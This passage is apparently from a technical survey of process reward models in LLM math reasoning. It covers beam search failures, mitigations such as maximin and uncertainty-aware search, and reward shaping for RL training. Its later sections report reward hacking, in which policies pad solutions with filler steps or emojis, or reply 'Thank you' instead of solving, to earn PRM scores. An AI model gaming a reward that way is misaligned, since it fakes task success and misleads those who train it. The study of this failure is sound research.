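An experiment in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* suggests that such shared errors are serious. In searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, Yu, Li and Wang replaced the fixed top-8 rule with a random draw that favored higher-scoring candidates. The most random version, which weighted candidates almost equally, kept a valid prefix more often than the top-8 rule did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on problems from a difficulty level absent from the training data.

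Independent random error can't produce that result, because if valid candidates score even slightly higher on average, the top 8 should contain one more often than a random 8. Clustering could explain it. Suppose the 64 candidates come from eight parents, and the only valid candidates are the 16 children of two of those parents. Eight candidates chosen at random will include a valid one 91 per cent of the time. But if the scorer overrates one of the other six parents, the top 8 may all be that parent's children. Systematic error could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

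Yu, Li and Wang also found that the scorer most often dropped every valid prefix in rounds where few candidates were valid. This is consistent with any of the three causes, because when only one candidate in 64 is valid, a single bad score can remove the only valid prefix, whatever caused that score.

Pruning can explain why a search does worse than repeated sampling, but it is a weaker explanation for why the same search loses accuracy as it grows. With M fixed at 4, one prefix survives each round when N is 4, and 64 survive when N is 256. Independent errors are much less likely to remove every good prefix from the larger search. Snell and colleagues found that this kind of beam search lost accuracy on easy questions as the budget grew, even though good prefixes should be most plentiful there. A more likely cause is an error shared by many candidates.

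### Features that the scorer overrates

Suppose one candidate step in a hundred has a feature that makes a PRM score it above every good step. The chance that at least one candidate has this feature is 4 per cent with 4 candidates, 47 per cent with 64, and 92 per cent with 256. A larger search is therefore far more likely to select a flawed step, even though the PRM is the same. The search then samples its next candidates from text that contains that step.

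Systematic error can also explain why the same scorer helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. By Iyengar's result, as N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of top-scoring solutions that are correct. If that share is 60 per cent, accuracy rises towards 60 per cent on a question that the policy answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, and falls towards 60 per cent on one that it answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. In practice the share differs between questions, but selection will hurt wherever top-scoring solutions are correct less often than the policy's solutions overall.

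Systematic error may explain the repetitive endings and very short solutions in Snell and colleagues' examples. But repetition isn't always a scoring error. In one example, the search converted between invented units, reached the correct answer, and then kept adding lines saying it had finished, most of which scored about 0.9. A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give a high score once the solution contains a correct answer, and empty remarks don't change that chance. Such a PRM doesn't penalize the extra lines, so the repetition wastes compute without making the answer wrong. The very short solutions are more worrying if they skip necessary reasoning. Examples can't show how often either pattern leads to a wrong answer.

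Best-of-N was enough to exploit the earlier PRM that Snell and colleagues had trained on another model's solutions, so exploitation doesn't require search. A scorer that wasn't trained on the kinds of mistake a policy makes may overrate all of them, and any method that favours high scores will then select them.

### Easy questions and large samples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, studied the errors of reward models directly. They used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as policies, and an ORM and a PRM from Skywork as scorers. They tested best-of-N and Monte Carlo tree search, and grouped the questions by how many of ten attempts the policy got right. The next table shows the percentage of questions solved on the 500 MATH questions, using Qwen with 128 samples.

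| Questions | Number | Majority vote | Best-of-128, ORM | Best-of-128, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 163 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 88.3 |
| Second group | 83 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.1 |
| Third group | 56 | 80.4 | 69.6 | 78.6 |
| Fourth group | 65 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| Hardest | 133 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| All | 500 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

In the second group, the PRM's choice was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions that a majority vote almost always got right. On the hardest questions, where the most common answer is usually wrong, the PRM's choice was right about four times as often as the vote.

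Li and colleagues conclude that reward models impair reasoning on simple questions, but they compare them with majority voting, which works very well when most samples are correct. The difference is smaller when the baseline is a single sample. The policy got at least nine of ten attempts right on the easiest questions, so one sample should be correct about 90 per cent of the time or slightly more. The PRM scored 88.3 per cent, so using it to choose from 128 solutions did not improve accuracy and may have lowered it slightly.

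The harm also depends on the benchmark. With the same policy and PRM on GSM8K, best-of-128 scored only 1.4 points below the vote in the easiest group and above it in every other group. On 200 questions from OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, best-of-32 with the PRM matched or beat the vote at every difficulty level.

Li and colleagues ran tree search with 32 passes per question and compared two ways of picking the final answer. Taking a majority vote among the search's solutions was more accurate on easy questions, while choosing the highest-scoring solution was more accurate on hard ones. On easy questions, then, a good part of the harm comes from how the final answer is picked rather than from the search itself. Ending the search with a vote could avoid that part.

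Their second claim is that reward models become worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones as the number of samples grows. They counted how often adding samples changed the selected answer from correct to incorrect. The count rose with the number of samples, and faster with reward models than with a majority vote. But adding samples also changes some answers from incorrect to correct, so accuracy depends on the balance between the two. With Qwen and the ORM on MATH, best-of-N scored 64 per cent with 16 samples, 67 with 32, 66 with 64 and 63 with 128.

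The differences behind that apparent rise and fall are too small to trust. In the difficulty table, the same policy and ORM reach 67.8 per cent with 128 samples, almost five points higher. When Li and colleagues ran best-of-N with the PRM five times on MATH, the results ranged from 61 to 70 per cent. The data fit a plateau just as well as a decline. The number of changes to wrong answers can also grow without the scorer getting worse, because the most convincing of 100 wrong solutions is harder to reject than the most convincing of ten.

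Li and colleagues suggest a systematic cause. For each question, they took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how often its answer appeared among the samples. Most of these answers appeared fewer than five times. They infer that reward models misjudge unusual solutions because their training data contains few of them. This inference holds only if the highest-scoring wrong answers are rarer than the answers of randomly chosen wrong solutions. If most wrong solutions have rare answers anyway, random scoring errors would produce the same result.

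Another of their results supports the idea that rare, overrated answers do harm. Weighted best-of-N is unlikely to select an answer that appears only once. In the five repeated runs with the PRM, it averaged 68.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.2 for ordinary best-of-N, and was more accurate in every run. This shows that isolated high scores lead to wrong selections, but those scores could come from random or systematic error.

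More varied sampling also made the reward models less useful. As Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes improbable text more common, best-of-N lost accuracy, while the majority vote and coverage stayed roughly level until the temperature passed 0.9. The samples still included correct solutions, but the reward models were worse at picking them. In tree search, five children per node worked better than more, and trees three or five steps deep worked better than deeper ones. A wider tree contains more unusual candidates that the reward model can score wrongly, and a deeper tree adds more steps at which it can do so. In beam search, variety protects against losing every good line of reasoning, but it also produces more of the text that reward models score wrongly.

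### Measurements that would separate the causes

A fall in accuracy at large budgets doesn't reveal its cause. Three further measurements on the same searches would narrow it down.

| Measurement | If random error dominates | If pruning dominates | If systematic error dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores of several PRMs with different training data | Accuracy improves clearly | Accuracy improves only if the average keeps more good prefixes | Little improvement where the PRMs share the flaw |
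| Finish the discarded prefixes and score the results | Correct solutions sometimes win and sometimes lose | Correct solutions appear and win | Correct solutions appear but lose |
| Compare wrong winners with randomly chosen wrong solutions | No feature stands out | No feature stands out | Some feature is more common among winners, increasingly so as N grows |

Scoring the same text again with the same frozen PRM adds no information, so the scores have to come from different PRMs or from rewordings that leave the mathematics unchanged. Language model judges that write out their reasoning can vary between runs, and Iyengar analyses what repeating their judgements can achieve. Over many judgements, the majority settles on the verdict the judge gives more than half the time for that candidate, so if the judge usually accepts a wrong answer, more judgements make the majority more likely to accept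 it too.

Iyengar's data suggest that shared errors are common. About a third of wrong answers to the MATH questions were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. If each judge had independently accepted wrong answers half the time, only 14 per cent would have been accepted by six or more. These judges assessed whole solutions, so the figure may not apply to PRMs scoring prefixes. It is consistent, though, with the modest benefit that Kwok and colleagues got from repeatedly scoring attempts at agent tasks.

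One can check whether a larger pool of solutions could lower accuracy by plotting, separately for each question, the share of solutions that are correct at each score. If that share keeps rising up to the highest scores, picking the top-scoring solution from more independent samples shouldn't lower accuracy, but if it falls near the top, accuracy will eventually drop as the pool grows. Combining questions would make the scorer look better than it is, because solutions to easy questions tend to score higher overall. On a set of software-engineering tasks, Iyengar found that a randomly chosen correct attempt outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79 per cent of the time when attempts were compared across all tasks, but only 75 per cent of the time when both came from the same task.

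The measurement that isolates the effect of pruning requires the most computation. Yu, Li and Wang came close to it by testing which prefixes were valid. But to blame pruning for a wrong answer, one would also need to know that the PRM would have preferred the correct solution if the search had finished it. A search with 64 candidates, 8 survivors and ten steps discards 560 prefixes per question, so sampling 16 continuations of each would add nearly 9,000 samples per question.

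## Search methods that rely less on each score

Beam search keeps a prefix that scores 0.90 and drops one that scores 0.88, even if the PRM's errors are often much larger than 0.02. Several newer methods give such small differences less influence. But random error, pruning and systematic error can each lower accuracy, and a method that addresses one may not address the others.

### Separate searches

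Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) introduced diverse verifier tree search, which Liu and colleagues later tested with seven PRMs. Hugging Face's researchers had examined the trees that beam search produced and found that a single high-scoring step could dominate the search.

With N = 256 and M = 4, 64 prefixes survive each round. Suppose one of them contains a flaw that makes the PRM overrate everything that follows. Its 4 continuations survive the next round, then 16, then 64, so after only three rounds every surviving prefix contains the flaw.

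Diverse verifier tree search splits the N candidates into N/M groups of M. In each group, the system keeps only the highest-scoring prefix, samples M continuations of it and repeats. Solutions from different groups are compared only once they are finished. If one candidate step in a hundred has the flaw, a group of four has about a 33 per cent chance of sampling it at least once in ten rounds. About 43 of the 64 groups therefore finish without it, which is enough to win a vote, but a flawed solution can still have the highest single score.

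The drawback is that the search can't reassign places from a weaker group to a stronger one. If all four candidates in a group are bad, the system still extends one of them. With N = M = 4, there is only one group, and the method is identical to beam search.

With Llama 3.2 1B as the policy and budgets of up to 256, Hugging Face found that ordinary beam search beat the separate searches at small budgets but lost to them at large ones. The gains at large budgets were on easy and medium problems, although beam search had lost to best-of-N only on the easy ones.

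A later comparison in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers five policies and three PRMs. The table gives accuracy on the 500 MATH questions, averaged over the policies and seven budgets from 4 to 256.

| PRM | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse verifier tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 61.4 | 57.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 65.7 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
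| Skywork | 65.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 |

Separate searches scored 1 to 2.5 points higher than beam search with every PRM. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, they still scored lower than best-of-N, so separating the searches didn't make up for a weak scorer.

### Trading score against variety

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, start from a model of the PRM's errors. The score of a prefix $s$ is

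$$\hat V(s)=V(s)+b(s)+\varepsilon(s)$$

where $V$ is the true value, $b$ is a bias that can't exceed a fixed limit, and $\varepsilon$ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Both the limit on the bias and $\sigma$ are largest at the first steps, when the answer is furthest away, and never grow after that.

In this model, a prefix is viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every prefix, because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. The model therefore makes most sense if "viable" means having a realistic chance of reaching the correct answer.

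Their main theorem concerns a search that keeps one prefix. Suppose a round has $n_v$ viable candidates and $n_h$ hopeless ones, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any hopeless one before noise. For any number $a$, the probability that a hopeless prefix outranks every viable one is at least

$$\Phi(a)^{n_v}\left[1-\Phi\left(a+\frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{n_h}\right]$$

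where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The first factor is the chance that no viable candidate gets a lucky score above a certain bar, and the second is the chance that at least one hopeless candidate clears it.

With 16 candidates, one of them viable, and a lead equal to one standard deviation of the noise, the best choice of $a$ gives a lower bound of 49 per cent on the failure probability. The exact probability is 74 per cent, so the bound is loose. If four of the 16 are viable, the bound drops to 14 per cent. A weak policy therefore raises the risk in two ways, by supplying fewer viable prefixes and more nonviable ones that could score highest by chance. Less noise can lower the risk per step, but the chance of having made at least one fatal choice still grows with every step.

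The theorem is about independent noise. The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, maximin search, is aimed mainly at errors that similar prefixes share. Instead of taking the top N/M scores, the system looks for the set $S$ of N/M prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i-\tilde B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between prefixes $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, based on the PRM's internal representations. If the PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have. The rule then maximizes the lowest true value consistent with the scores, which explains the name.

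Suppose two prefixes in Mia's shopping problem make the same error, 6 × 5 = 35, in slightly different wordings, and the PRM overrates them at 0.90 and 0.88. A correct prefix scores 0.80. Beam search with two survivors keeps both flawed prefixes. Now suppose the flawed prefixes have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the correct prefix has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, and $\tilde B$ is 0.3. The flawed pair then has a value of 1.78 − 0.58 = 1.20, while the best flawed prefix and the correct one together have a value of 1.70 − 0.44 = 1.26, so the correct prefix survives, though it would not if $\tilde B$ were 0.1.

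When only one prefix survives, every candidate gets the same penalty, so the rule has no effect on the kind of search that the main theorem describes. A second theorem gives conditions under which the rule rejects a set of only hopeless prefixes. The hopeless prefixes must resemble each other more than they resemble the best viable prefix, and their lead in score must be small. But the set that replaces them may also contain no viable prefix.

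### How large the maximin gain is

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with M = 4, using a Skywork PRM, two small policies, and budgets of 16 and 64. They report that the rule improved on ordinary PRM-guided beam search by an average of 17 to 35 per cent and gave the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

The percentages are relative, and the paper's results table doesn't reproduce the range. Averaging the relative gains over the four benchmarks gives 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B at a budget of 16 and 3 per cent at 64. For Phi-3.5-mini the figures are 26 and 9 per cent. The large values come mostly from the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. Phi's accuracy there rose from 4.4 to 8.9 per cent at a budget of 16, a relative gain of about 100 per cent, but this is only between one and two more problems solved. Over all 16 settings, the average gain is 2.1 percentage points. Four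 of the 14 best results are ties.

The results on the 500 MATH questions are more informative.

| Policy and budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin search beat best-of-N in all four rows, while ordinary beam search beat it in only one. Most of the differences are small for a test of 500 questions, but they are in the same direction. Choosing the survivors added less than 1 per cent to the running time. The experiment used at most 64 candidates, so it doesn't show whether the rule prevents losses at 256.

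In another test, Joo and Klabjan added independent noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH questions. With noise of standard deviation 1, beam search lost 12.7 per cent of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4 per cent. These percentages are consistent with drops from 71 to 62 correct answers and from 74 to 73, although the paper also gives noise-free scores of 76 and 79 for the same questions.

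This is evidence of protection against random error, but the penalty was derived for a different kind of error. The protection may come from how the system sets $\tilde B$. Without labelled data, it uses the largest change in score within a solution as a sign of unreliability. Added noise makes the scores fluctuate more, which raises the penalty and shifts the choice from score towards variety. On the same 100 questions, fixed values of $\tilde B$ gave 71 to 78 correct answers, while the adaptive value gave 79.

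### Scoring doubtful prefixes again

Song and colleagues address a different failure, in which a PRM scores text unlike its training data and the score doesn't show that it is unreliable. They estimate the PRM's uncertainty with *Monte Carlo dropout*. The system switches off a random 7 to 10 per cent of the units in parts of the PRM's network, scores the prefix, and repeats this with a new random selection. If the scores vary widely, the PRM's training probably did little to determine what it should output for that prefix.

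In one example, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct step scored 0.76. The standard deviation over repeated scores was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one.

The search works as follows:

1. The PRM scores every prefix seven times.
2. The system marks a prefix as uncertain if its scores vary by more than a set threshold.
3. An uncertain prefix gets more scoring passes if its average, plus a bonus, comes close to the best average among the certain ones.
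4. The system distributes the continuations among all prefixes, giving more to those with higher averages.

The last step alone makes the search rely less on each score. With the settings Song and colleagues used, a wrong prefix averaging 0.85 would get about 61 per cent of the continuations and a correct one averaging 0.76 would get 39 per cent, while a beam of width one would drop the correct prefix. To isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, they ran the same search with a single score per prefix. Adding the estimate raised accuracy on MATH by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairings of policy and PRM, with the largest gain for Llama 3.1 8B with the Math-Shepherd PRM.

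Averaged over the same policies and budgets as in the earlier table, the method reached 64.9 per cent with the Math-Shepherd PRM, 73.7 with Qwen's and 73.1 with Skywork's. It therefore beat best-of-N even with the PRM that had made beam search worse. The comparison counts the compute used for the extra scoring. On the hardware used, generating one step took as long as about 18 scoring passes, so the seven initial passes took roughly as long as generating 0.4 of a step.

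In a second version, a small trained controller adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search. This version averaged 72.4 per cent over all 15 pairings, compared with 70.6 for fixed settings. The 72.4 figure is based on the values in the results table; the paper's text gives 73.7. Song and colleagues trained the controller on MATH questions with known answers, so part of the extra gain may depend on training on similar questions.

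Their theory explains less than their experiments do. They prove that the loss from unfamiliar text grows linearly with the number of steps under ordinary selection, and more slowly if the PRM scores each prefix more often as the search proceeds. The second result assumes that the average over many versions of the PRM equals the true value, which rules out systematic error. If every version overrates very short solutions, the scores will agree and the system will treat them as reliable. Averaging also removes some variation that dropout itself introduced, so a steadier score isn't always more accurate.

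### Going back instead of maximizing

Rohatgi and colleagues state that beam search can fail even with an exact value function, if it is the wrong kind. They distinguish value functions that measure the average reward over the base policy's completions, which Monte Carlo labels estimate, from those that measure the highest reward any completion can still reach.

Sampling steps in proportion to their value can earn a higher reward than keeping only the highest-valued prefix, even when the values are exact. Suppose that first step A always leads to an answer worth 0.6, and first step B leads equally often to answers worth 1 and 0. The average values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so a search that keeps one prefix picks A and ends with 0.6. The sampler picks B 45 per cent of the time and then always finds the answer worth 1, because the other answer has value 0. Its average reward is 0.78.

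Something similar can happen when the only reward is correctness. Suppose prefix A has one hard step left, which the policy gets right 12 per cent of the time, and prefix B has ten easy steps left, each with an 80 per cent success rate, as in the earlier ten-step example. Their exact values, which are the probabilities that the base policy would finish correctly without search, are 0.12 and 0.11, so search ranks A higher. But with four candidates per step and a perfect judge to choose among them, search would finish A correctly 40 per cent of the time and B 98 per cent.

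Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk that can erase steps. From a prefix $s$, the walk moves to a continuation $c$ with weight $\pi(c\mid s)\,\hat V(c)$ or erases the last step with weight $\hat V(s)$. With exact values, the continuation weights add up to $V(s)$, so the walk goes forward and back equally often. If a scorer gives a prefix 0.9 but its continuations average 0.1, the walk goes back on 90 per cent of its moves from there. The walk can therefore use later scores to undo an early mistake, which pruning rules out.

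The aim is to draw finished solutions with probabilities proportional to the policy's probability times the final reward. The main guarantee makes two assumptions. The final reward has to be exact, as with a reliable program test, and every prefix score has to be within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. The sampler then gets as close as desired to the target distribution. Errors in the prefix scores affect only how long this takes. For solutions of T steps, one run takes a number of moves that grows roughly as

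$$T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

A run may stop at an unfinished prefix, and restarting until one ends at a finished solution takes up to about T times as much computation.

This guarantee covers systematic error, because it doesn't require errors to be independent or to average zero. However, the bound on the number of moves grows quickly with the error factor. If scores can be off by a factor of 2, the bound grows 16-fold. If a PRM gives 0.9 to a prefix with a true value of 0.01, the factor is 90 and the bound grows 66-million-fold. The guarantee also requires that a prefix with no chance of success score exactly zero.

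Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't require an exact final reward and assumes only that scores are accurate on average over good solutions. The sampler then gives most good solutions at least a minimum share of their target probability. They suggest adding best-of-N at the end to select a good answer, which again requires a way to recognize the best sample.

The experiments use small tasks outside mathematics. On sequences of 32 brackets that have to match, no setting of the two baselines was both more accurate and more varied than the walk. One baseline was the search that keeps the best block at each point. When generating Python test cases, where both methods had exact final rewards, the walk matched the target distribution of lengths more closely than one-way sampling. The walk usually needed more computation, and the results don't show whether it would beat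 PRM-guided beam search on MATH at an equal budget.

### Choosing how hard to select

A system can also keep its scorer but select less strictly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this for finished answers in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and call it hedging. Under their main theorem, the true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

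Iyengar's result for large N, though, implies that accuracy must decline if at any budget it exceeds the share of correct solutions at the very top of the score range. Suppose that 20 per cent of solutions in the lower half of the score range are correct, compared with 40 per cent in the top 1 per cent and 80 per cent of the rest.

| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 50% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 61% | 43% |

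The theorem as stated is too broad because it applies to any bounded true reward. If the top 0.001 per cent of solutions in this example were all correct, accuracy would change direction twice, rising at first, then falling to about 40 per cent, then rising towards 100. Accuracy is guaranteed to change direction only once if the share of correct solutions changes direction at most once as the score rises.

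Khalaf and colleagues consider three ways to control the strength of selection. The first limits N. The second, soft best-of-N, draws one of the N samples at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. The third, best-of-Poisson, runs best-of-N with a random number of samples and has only one setting to tune. When scores are evenly distributed, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy's at the same average score.

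The tuning algorithm HedgeTune finds the setting at which true reward peaks. It requires samples with both proxy scores and true rewards, which in mathematics means questions with known answers. In the example above, it would choose an N of about 7. A single setting would still not suit every question, because the best N differs between easy and hard ones. HedgeTune is designed for reranking, but a developer could similarly use labelled questions to tune N and M for beam search.

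### What each method needs

| Method | Needs besides a PRM | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse verifier tree search | Nothing | Stops one lucky score from taking over | Helps if the flaw is rare and the system ends with a vote |
| Maximin search | The PRM's internal representations and an error scale | Lost little accuracy in the added-noise test | Helps if overrated prefixes resemble each other |
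| Uncertainty-aware search | Repeated scoring and tuned thresholds | Averages out part of it | Helps only where versions of the PRM disagree |
| Backtracking sampler | The policy's probabilities and, for the main guarantee, exact final rewards | Covered within a fixed factor | Covered within a fixed factor |
| Tuned best-of-N | True rewards for tuning | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

The first three methods get all their information about correctness from the PRM. They limit how much any one score can affect the search, much as reward clipping limits the effect of any one reward in training. This works when the PRM's mistakes are isolated, confined to one group of similar prefixes, or visible as disagreement between repeated scores. If a PRM confidently overrates steps containing a flaw that appears in many different lines of reasoning, separate searches will each run into the flaw,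 diversifying the candidates won't avoid it, and repeated scores will all be too high.

Correcting an error of that kind takes outside information, and the table lists two sources. An exact final check can reject a wrong solution to the current question. Labelled questions can show that accuracy peaks at eight samples, but not which of the eight is right on a new question.

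## Training a policy on step scores

Developers can also use step scores to change the policy's weights. They can do this directly, through reinforcement learning with the scores as rewards, or indirectly, by using the scores to guide a search on training questions and then training the policy to imitate the solutions the search found.

### How a step score becomes an update

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a solution and each step $t$ earns a reward $r_t$. The algorithm credits a step with all the rewards from that step to the end of the solution:

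$$G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_n$$

This sum is the *return*. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from it, such as the average return of other solutions to the same question. The step becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm of this kind, samples a group of solutions to each question and uses the group's average as the baseline.

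If the training questions come with an answer key, a program can assign a *verifiable reward*, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On its own, this reward gives every step in a solution the same credit. In Mia's flawed solution, the valid first step (4 × 3 = 12) gets no more credit than the incorrect second step (6 × 5 = 35). A PRM can score the two steps differently, but whether this helps depends on how its scores are used to compute the return.

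### Sums, differences and minimums

The simplest choice is to use each score as the reward for its step. If every step scores 0.9, a solution with five steps earns 4.5 and one with ten steps earns 9.0. The policy can double its reward by writing twice as many steps, whether or not the extra steps help solve the problem.

One remedy is to reward each step with its own score minus the previous step's score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. If every step scores 0.9, the total is zero regardless of the solution's length. The penalty for an error falls on the step where it occurs. In Mia's flawed solution, step 2 receives 0.08 − 0.97 = −0.89.

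*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) links PRMs to a classical result called potential-based reward shaping. Under this result, adding the differences between consecutive scores to the final reward doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the score counts as zero once the solution is finished. The differences then add up to minus the score of the question alone, which no policy can influence. The guide overstates the link when it calls PRMs a direct application of this result, because the guarantee doesn't cover adding up raw scores or using the last score minus the first, which still rewards a high final score.

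Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, take the difference the other way round. If $z_k$ is the PRM's score after step $k$, the reward for that step is

$$r_k=z_k-z_{k+1}$$

The last step gets no reward from the PRM, because the answer key is used to check it, and the step before it gets its full score. The return from step $k$ is then $z_k$ plus the reward for a correct answer. In Mia's correct solution, the PRM contributes 0.97 to the return from step 1, 0.96 to the return from step 2 and 0.95 to the return from step 3. Extra steps at the end don't increase the returns from earlier steps.

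In this version, every score except the first cancels when the rewards are summed over the whole solution, so a policy that maximized the total would gain nothing from a better second or third step. The later scores affect training only because the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step on, which leaves out the amount that the step's score subtracted from the previous step's reward.

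Gao and colleagues also tried clipping, which pays

$$r_k=\min(z_k-\eta,\,0)$$

for some threshold $\eta$. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a filler step that scores 0.12 costs 0.68. The policy can avoid losses by making fewer bad steps, but it can't earn anything by adding good ones.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases returns on the minimum step score. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. This resembles the minimum rule for reranking, though in practice the paper uses a smooth version that gives low scores most of the weight.

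| Form | Five steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | What an extra step can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | Raises the total if its score is above zero |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | Raises it if the extra step scores above the average |
| Last score minus first | 0 | 0 | Changes it only through the new last score |
| Gao and colleagues' difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | Leaves the credit of earlier steps alone |
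| Clipped at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | Lowers it or leaves it alone |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | Lowers it or leaves it alone |

The minimum and the clipped sum remove the incentive to pad, but they create a milder incentive to write less, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

### Clipping and differences in practice

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. Every run used a verifiable reward, and some runs added scores from an ORM or from a PRM with Monte Carlo labels. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. A greedy answer always takes the policy's most probable next token, while a sampled answer draws each token at random according to the policy's probabilities.

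| Training reward | Greedy answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With PRM, summed (first epoch) | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With PRM, clipped | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With PRM, differences | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| With PRM, clipped, then differences | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The ORM made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that its prediction of whether an answer is correct adds nothing when the answer is already checked against a key.

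Training on summed PRM scores cut the policy's accuracy to less than half its starting value within one epoch. The policy had learned to write many short steps, some only a single word or emoji. In one example, filler steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the solution contained so many that its return reached 146, while a correct answer was worth 5 in these runs. Standardizing the scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after the second epoch and 12.4 per cent after the fifth.

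Gao and colleagues tested two other common fixes by adding repeated steps to correct solutions and comparing the returns. Neither subtracting a fixed penalty per step nor dividing the reward by length reliably gave the padded solutions a lower return than the originals.

Combining clipping with differences stopped the collapse, but the best greedy result was less than one point above that of the run without a PRM. For this policy, most of the benefit of the better reward form came from undoing the harm caused by summing the step scores. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of up to 7 billion parameters, and the combined form did better than the verifiable reward alone on nearly every measure.

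### The minimum form, with and without answers

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared a verifiable reward, the PRM alone, and a mixture of PRM scores on every problem and a verifiable reward on a tenth of them.

With the sum form, training collapsed at step 25, even in the mixture. One of their examples shows why. The solution began with three steps of general planning, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The sum form made the planning more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. The minimum form made every step of that solution less likely, with the largest decrease for the first wrong step.

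With the minimum form, the PRM alone trained a good policy for more than 200 training steps. At about step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. The policy had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. This PRM scores each step of a reply from the text up to that point, so its scores can't reflect the absence of a solution later on, and an empty pleasantry contains no mistake. Cheng and colleagues saw this decline in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

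The baseline can also bring back a length incentive. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the group's average reward per step at every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a lowest score of 0.9, a two-step solution ends up with 0.7 and a ten-step solution with −0.1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

The next table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

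| Policy | Before training | Verifiable reward | PRM alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The mixture was best for all three policies, although it used only about 800 known answers. Runs with the PRM also needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH questions. But the largest gain, five points for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, comes almost entirely from one competition with 40 problems, where the mixture scored 82.5 per cent and the verifiable reward 60.0. Without that competition, the gain averages 0.6 points. The figures also come from the best saved version of each policy. For the PRM alone, picking a version from before the decline requires a measure of true accuracy, which the PRM doesn't provide.

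Checking final answers doesn't prevent every failure either. In a mixed run with the PRM's rewards doubled, accuracy collapsed within five updates, starting at step 361. The policy had produced long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used a KL penalty, but it did not prevent these failures.

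### High scores without correct answers

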